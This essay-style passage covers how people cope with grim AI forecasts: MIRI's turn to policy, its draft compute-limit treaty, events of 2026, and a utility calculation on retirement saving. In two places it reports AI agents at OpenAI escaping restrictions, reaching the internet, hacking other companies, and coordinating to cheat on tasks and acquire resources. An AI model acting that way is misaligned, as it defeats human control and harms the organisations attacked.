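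Pessimism can be comforting too. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* observes that uncertainty is hard to bear, and that bad news hurts less when a person has already given up hope. People may be tempted to raise their P(doom) to feel more certain. A belief in certain doom can then work like a convenient assumption, since it spares them from continuing to look for ways to help.

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky describes how he copes. He regards going mad at the end of the world as a cliché, reminds himself that the story is not about him, and simply decides to stay sane. To do this he separates plans from predictions, as James's climber would need to do once he had decided to jump. For example, Yudkowsky can get himself out of bed by picturing himself getting up and treating the picture as an instruction, without raising his estimate of how likely he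 is to do it.

Yudkowsky doubts that many people can copy his methods and tells them to find their own. One reader replied that avoiding melodrama is not enough, because someone who has always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world may not know how to respond sensibly if the world is going to end.

In 2022, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them. This is reasonable advice about motivation, because different attitudes motivate different people, but it would be bad advice for estimating the odds, which don't depend on whether someone thinks in terms of dignity or outs.

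## What people and organisations with grim forecasts have done

People who expect a catastrophe still have to decide how to spend their money and working lives. Their choices show what seemed sensible to them, but it is too early to tell who was right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has left the fullest record because it has published its reasons each time it changed course.

### MIRI's change of course

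Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. In 2017 it began a new research programme, which Soares judged in 2020 to have "largely failed".

MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve the problem in time, and they had gained some hope in governments because the public and officials took the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. At one US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

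MIRI wrote in the update that "policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. If they refused, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to order a halt later. It also hoped to lay groundwork that governments could use if a major AI disaster that humanity survived gave them an opening to act.

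One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's advantage in the longer run lay in research, and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical argument aimed at the public. Her objection is about how much difference MIRI's own work would make. Policy might be humanity's most likely route to survival and still be a poor use of MIRI's staff, if other people could do that work better.

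Some readers doubted the pessimism behind the decision. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the technical problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failures were weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Another worried that if MIRI told everyone that safety research was nearly hopeless and the research then seemed to go well, people might stop listening to its other warnings.

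### The book and the draft agreement

The goal of MIRI's communications strategy (2024) was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI held that nothing less would be enough. Its largest effort was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. This is encouraging, but it is the institute's own account. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million but raised just over $1.8 million, along with all the matching funds on offer, though some generous donations arrived later.

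In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers compared several ways the world might handle AI and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a halt. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty setting out what a halt would require, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system. They measure this in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that training takes.

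| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The upper limit is low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. To enforce the limits, the coalition would trace existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other means.

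Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they think partial agreements would gain little time. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by America and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years. They admit that their plan would give up useful technology and America's lead, could help authoritarian governments, and lacks the political will it needs. They wrote it to give leaders a starting point for negotiations if they ever wanted a deal.

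A draft like this has to be revised repeatedly if it is to stay ready for use. As algorithms improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will permit more dangerous systems each year. Chips may also spread to places where inspectors can't easily find them.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed that the world's major powers delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, as saying it is still good to recommend the right policy even to people who probably won't listen.

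Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises RAND's broader strategy as keeping all options open. RAND recommends that the United States invest in safety, tools for verifying possible agreements, and "break-glass" plans for crises. These would be useful whether or not anyone agrees to a halt. But RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, and some steps towards that could make a deal with China harder to reach.

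### Which events of 2026 were openings

Public alarm about AI had risen once before, in 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls that most people then moved on and began using AI to plan birthday parties. The events of 2026 gave campaigners a second chance.

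Some of these events had nothing to do with campaigning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, lists the year's incidents. AI agents inside OpenAI began breaking out of their restrictions in May and reached the internet, and in July they started hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources.

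Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Yudkowsky had tried for years to convey the same message, with little success. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Shapira (2026) lists among the season's events in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

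MIRI may have contributed indirectly, since it had warned of this danger for two decades before Coxon did, but nobody can measure that influence. Campaigners can take more direct credit for the book, which Representative Brad Sherman held up in Congress in January. MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary on AI risk made by others. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than most documentaries, but MIRI conceded in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* that it had not reached a critical mass.

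| Possible opening | Who or what produced it | What was ready | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic supports having the option to pause (June) | A developer | MIRI's campaign for a halt | MIRI asks supporters to write to their representatives |
| OpenAI's agents hack other companies (July) | Failures of control | The book and the draft agreement | Wider alarm, but no halt |
| Coxon's warning and the employees' letter (September) | Insiders | The same | Members of Congress call for a pause |
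| OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model's own failures | Proposals for a wider halt | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |
| The US–China summit (September) | The two governments | The draft agreement and a MIRI memo on China's willingness to talk | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue |

Reuters reported the results of the summit in September. Such talks could lead to an agreement on limits, but a channel for reporting incidents does not limit anything.

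MIRI moved quickly that autumn, publishing "Meeting the moment" and a statement by Scher that its leaders endorsed, and updating its memo on China in October. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), another campaigner for a ban, urged governments to act on what they had already seen rather than wait for another warning shot. Waiting for openings is risky because each new warning may be worse than the last.

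Governments and companies took several smaller steps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #188* that the big technology companies had signed a "morally binding" safety accord at the White House. Under the accord, they were permitted to agree on safety standards together and were asked to let outside evaluators work in their offices. His *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had allowed outside evaluators in at least some form, and that Dario Amodei had published a five-part proposal for AI legislation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

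There were setbacks in the same months. The White House was cutting off the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. OpenAI fired three safety employees, and thezvi's *AI #189* described personal attacks on people and groups linked to AI safety. Companies also kept releasing more powerful models. thezvi's *AI #196* covered new ones from OpenAI and Google in late November and reported that some joint guardrails were on the way. MIRI's draft would almost certainly have forbidden training those models.

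In the opening-and-readiness model, the opening came and a plan was ready, but the success MIRI wanted had not followed within about three months. Three months is a short time for an international treaty, so this is only weak evidence that the plan cannot work. Measures that companies could accept without stopping, such as outside evaluators, did move forward. Scher and colleagues partly allowed for this by describing stages that build up to the full agreement. A campaigner who could offer only the final stage would have had little to propose at the White House.

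### One participant's record of hope and pessimism

In April 2026, before most of these events, a member of the AI safety community asked in the series *Have we already lost?* whether doom had become both likely and beyond the community's control. The writer answered no, but said that finding the question unavoidable reflected a gloomier outlook than in 2024.

Two of the reasons for gloom had a good side. Fast progress in AI made the dangers concrete, and people tend to be more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones. The writer thought the United States' new hostility towards Europe made European governments more willing to act against an American project that their leaders considered catastrophic.

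Several older reasons for hope remained. Most people in AI did not want to die, the American public distrusted the industry, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams still existed. The public's distrust had more to do with jobs and electricity than extinction, so it might not lead to the policies the writer wanted.

The writer also had two new reasons for hope. The first was that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, which revived plans that depend on a cautious company having the best models. The second was that improvised safety methods had kept working at higher levels of ability than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly with little prompting, and the writer had seen no deliberate sabotage of the companies' work.

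The second of these reasons did not hold up. Within three months, OpenAI's agents were working together to evade restrictions. One commenter had already objected that success so far was consistent with forecasts in which the trouble begins later. Another feared that political polarisation, or violence by people loosely linked to the cause, would destroy public support. The first silver lining held up better than the new reason for hope, because the fast progress that worried the writer also produced the incidents that got the public's attention.

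### Soares and his retirement savings

Soares has a retirement account from his time as an engineer at Google, but he told the head of The Atlantic that he hasn't contributed to it "for a decade". IBTimes UK reports that he stopped when he began working full-time on AI safety. He thinks extinction is more likely than not, but Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he doesn't think it is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it.

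A 50% chance of catastrophe halves the expected value of money set aside for later. If $1,000 grows at 4% a year above inflation, it is worth about $3,243 after 30 years. With a 50% chance of being alive to spend it, the expected value is about $1,622, so saving still looks better than spending the $1,000 today. If the 50% risk returns every decade, the chance of surviving all three decades is 12.5% and the expected value falls to about $405, so spending the money today looks better.

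A better calculation uses utility instead of money. Suppose someone earns 100 units over a working life and saves x of them for a retirement of equal length, with no other income. Suppose also that each doubling of spending adds the same utility. If p is the chance of a retirement in which the savings are useful, the saver should maximise

ln(100 − x) + p × ln(x).

Interest adds a constant to the second logarithm, so it does not affect the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 100p / (1 + p).

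| Chance that savings will be useful | Best share of income to save |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 12.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |

A saver who comes to believe in a 50% chance of catastrophe should therefore cut their saving by a third. Saving nothing can still be reasonable for someone with other resources. Ignoring interest, a person with a 50% chance of reaching retirement should save nothing if a pension or later work would bring in at least 50 units.

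People who survive may still not need their savings. Elon Musk, for example, thinks AI and robots will make everyone rich, so people may not need to save. Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance and Musk's future a 20% chance would put the chance of needing the money at only 30%.

The Vietnamese news site Soha argues instead, in *Chuyên gia an toàn AI ngừng tiết kiệm hưu trí*, that the safest choice is to keep contributing to retirement savings, because money won't matter if AI kills everyone, but people who stopped saving will be much worse off if it doesn't. This ignores what people give up by saving. Money in a retirement account cannot pay for anything during the years before a catastrophe, and those years matter more if they are the last. Taken literally, the argument would also imply that people should save almost everything they earn.

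### Careers and peace of mind

People with similar fears have made opposite career choices. Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger was still working there when he said he agreed with Coxon's warning. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left the UK AI Security Institute after a year so that she could speak freely. Such choices depend on the forecast, but also on what someone can change from inside an organisation, who would replace them and whether they can afford to leave.

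Hastings-Woodhouse has also objected to telling people that the situation is totally hopeless. One of MIRI's readers feared that widespread hopelessness would discourage people from trying new research ideas. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to advance dangerously fast, wrote at Thanksgiving that he was immensely thankful to have finally taken a real vacation. These are anecdotes, but they fit the advice in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* to sacrifice less of the present.

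Late in 2026, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, several forecasters moved their predictions of superhuman AI researchers forward to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considered this possible but less likely than not. He argued that a good plan has to work whether the decisive events come in 2027 or later. A student could follow this advice by starting useful work now without abandoning a degree, and a worried employee by keeping enough savings to resign. MIRI takes a similar approach to its finances, aiming to hold two years of spending in reserve, which lets it hire for longer projects without assuming that it has decades.

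Such plans appeal to people who don't trust their own forecasts because a compromise often does little harm whichever forecast is right. Suppose the saver cannot decide whether the chance of needing the money is 50% or 100%, and saves 40% of their income. The mistake is as bad as losing about 1% of their spending if the true chance is 50%, and 2% if it is 100%. Someone who saved only 1% of their income and then lived to retire would be as badly off as if they had saved the right amount and lost 80% of their spending in both periods.

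Compromise works less well for some goals. A person who does half the training for each of two professions may qualify for neither, and a campaign that divides its effort between a treaty and a research programme may do too little to achieve either. A movement can solve this by letting different groups prepare for different futures. An individual has only one old age to pay for, so has more reason not to stake everything on a single forecast.
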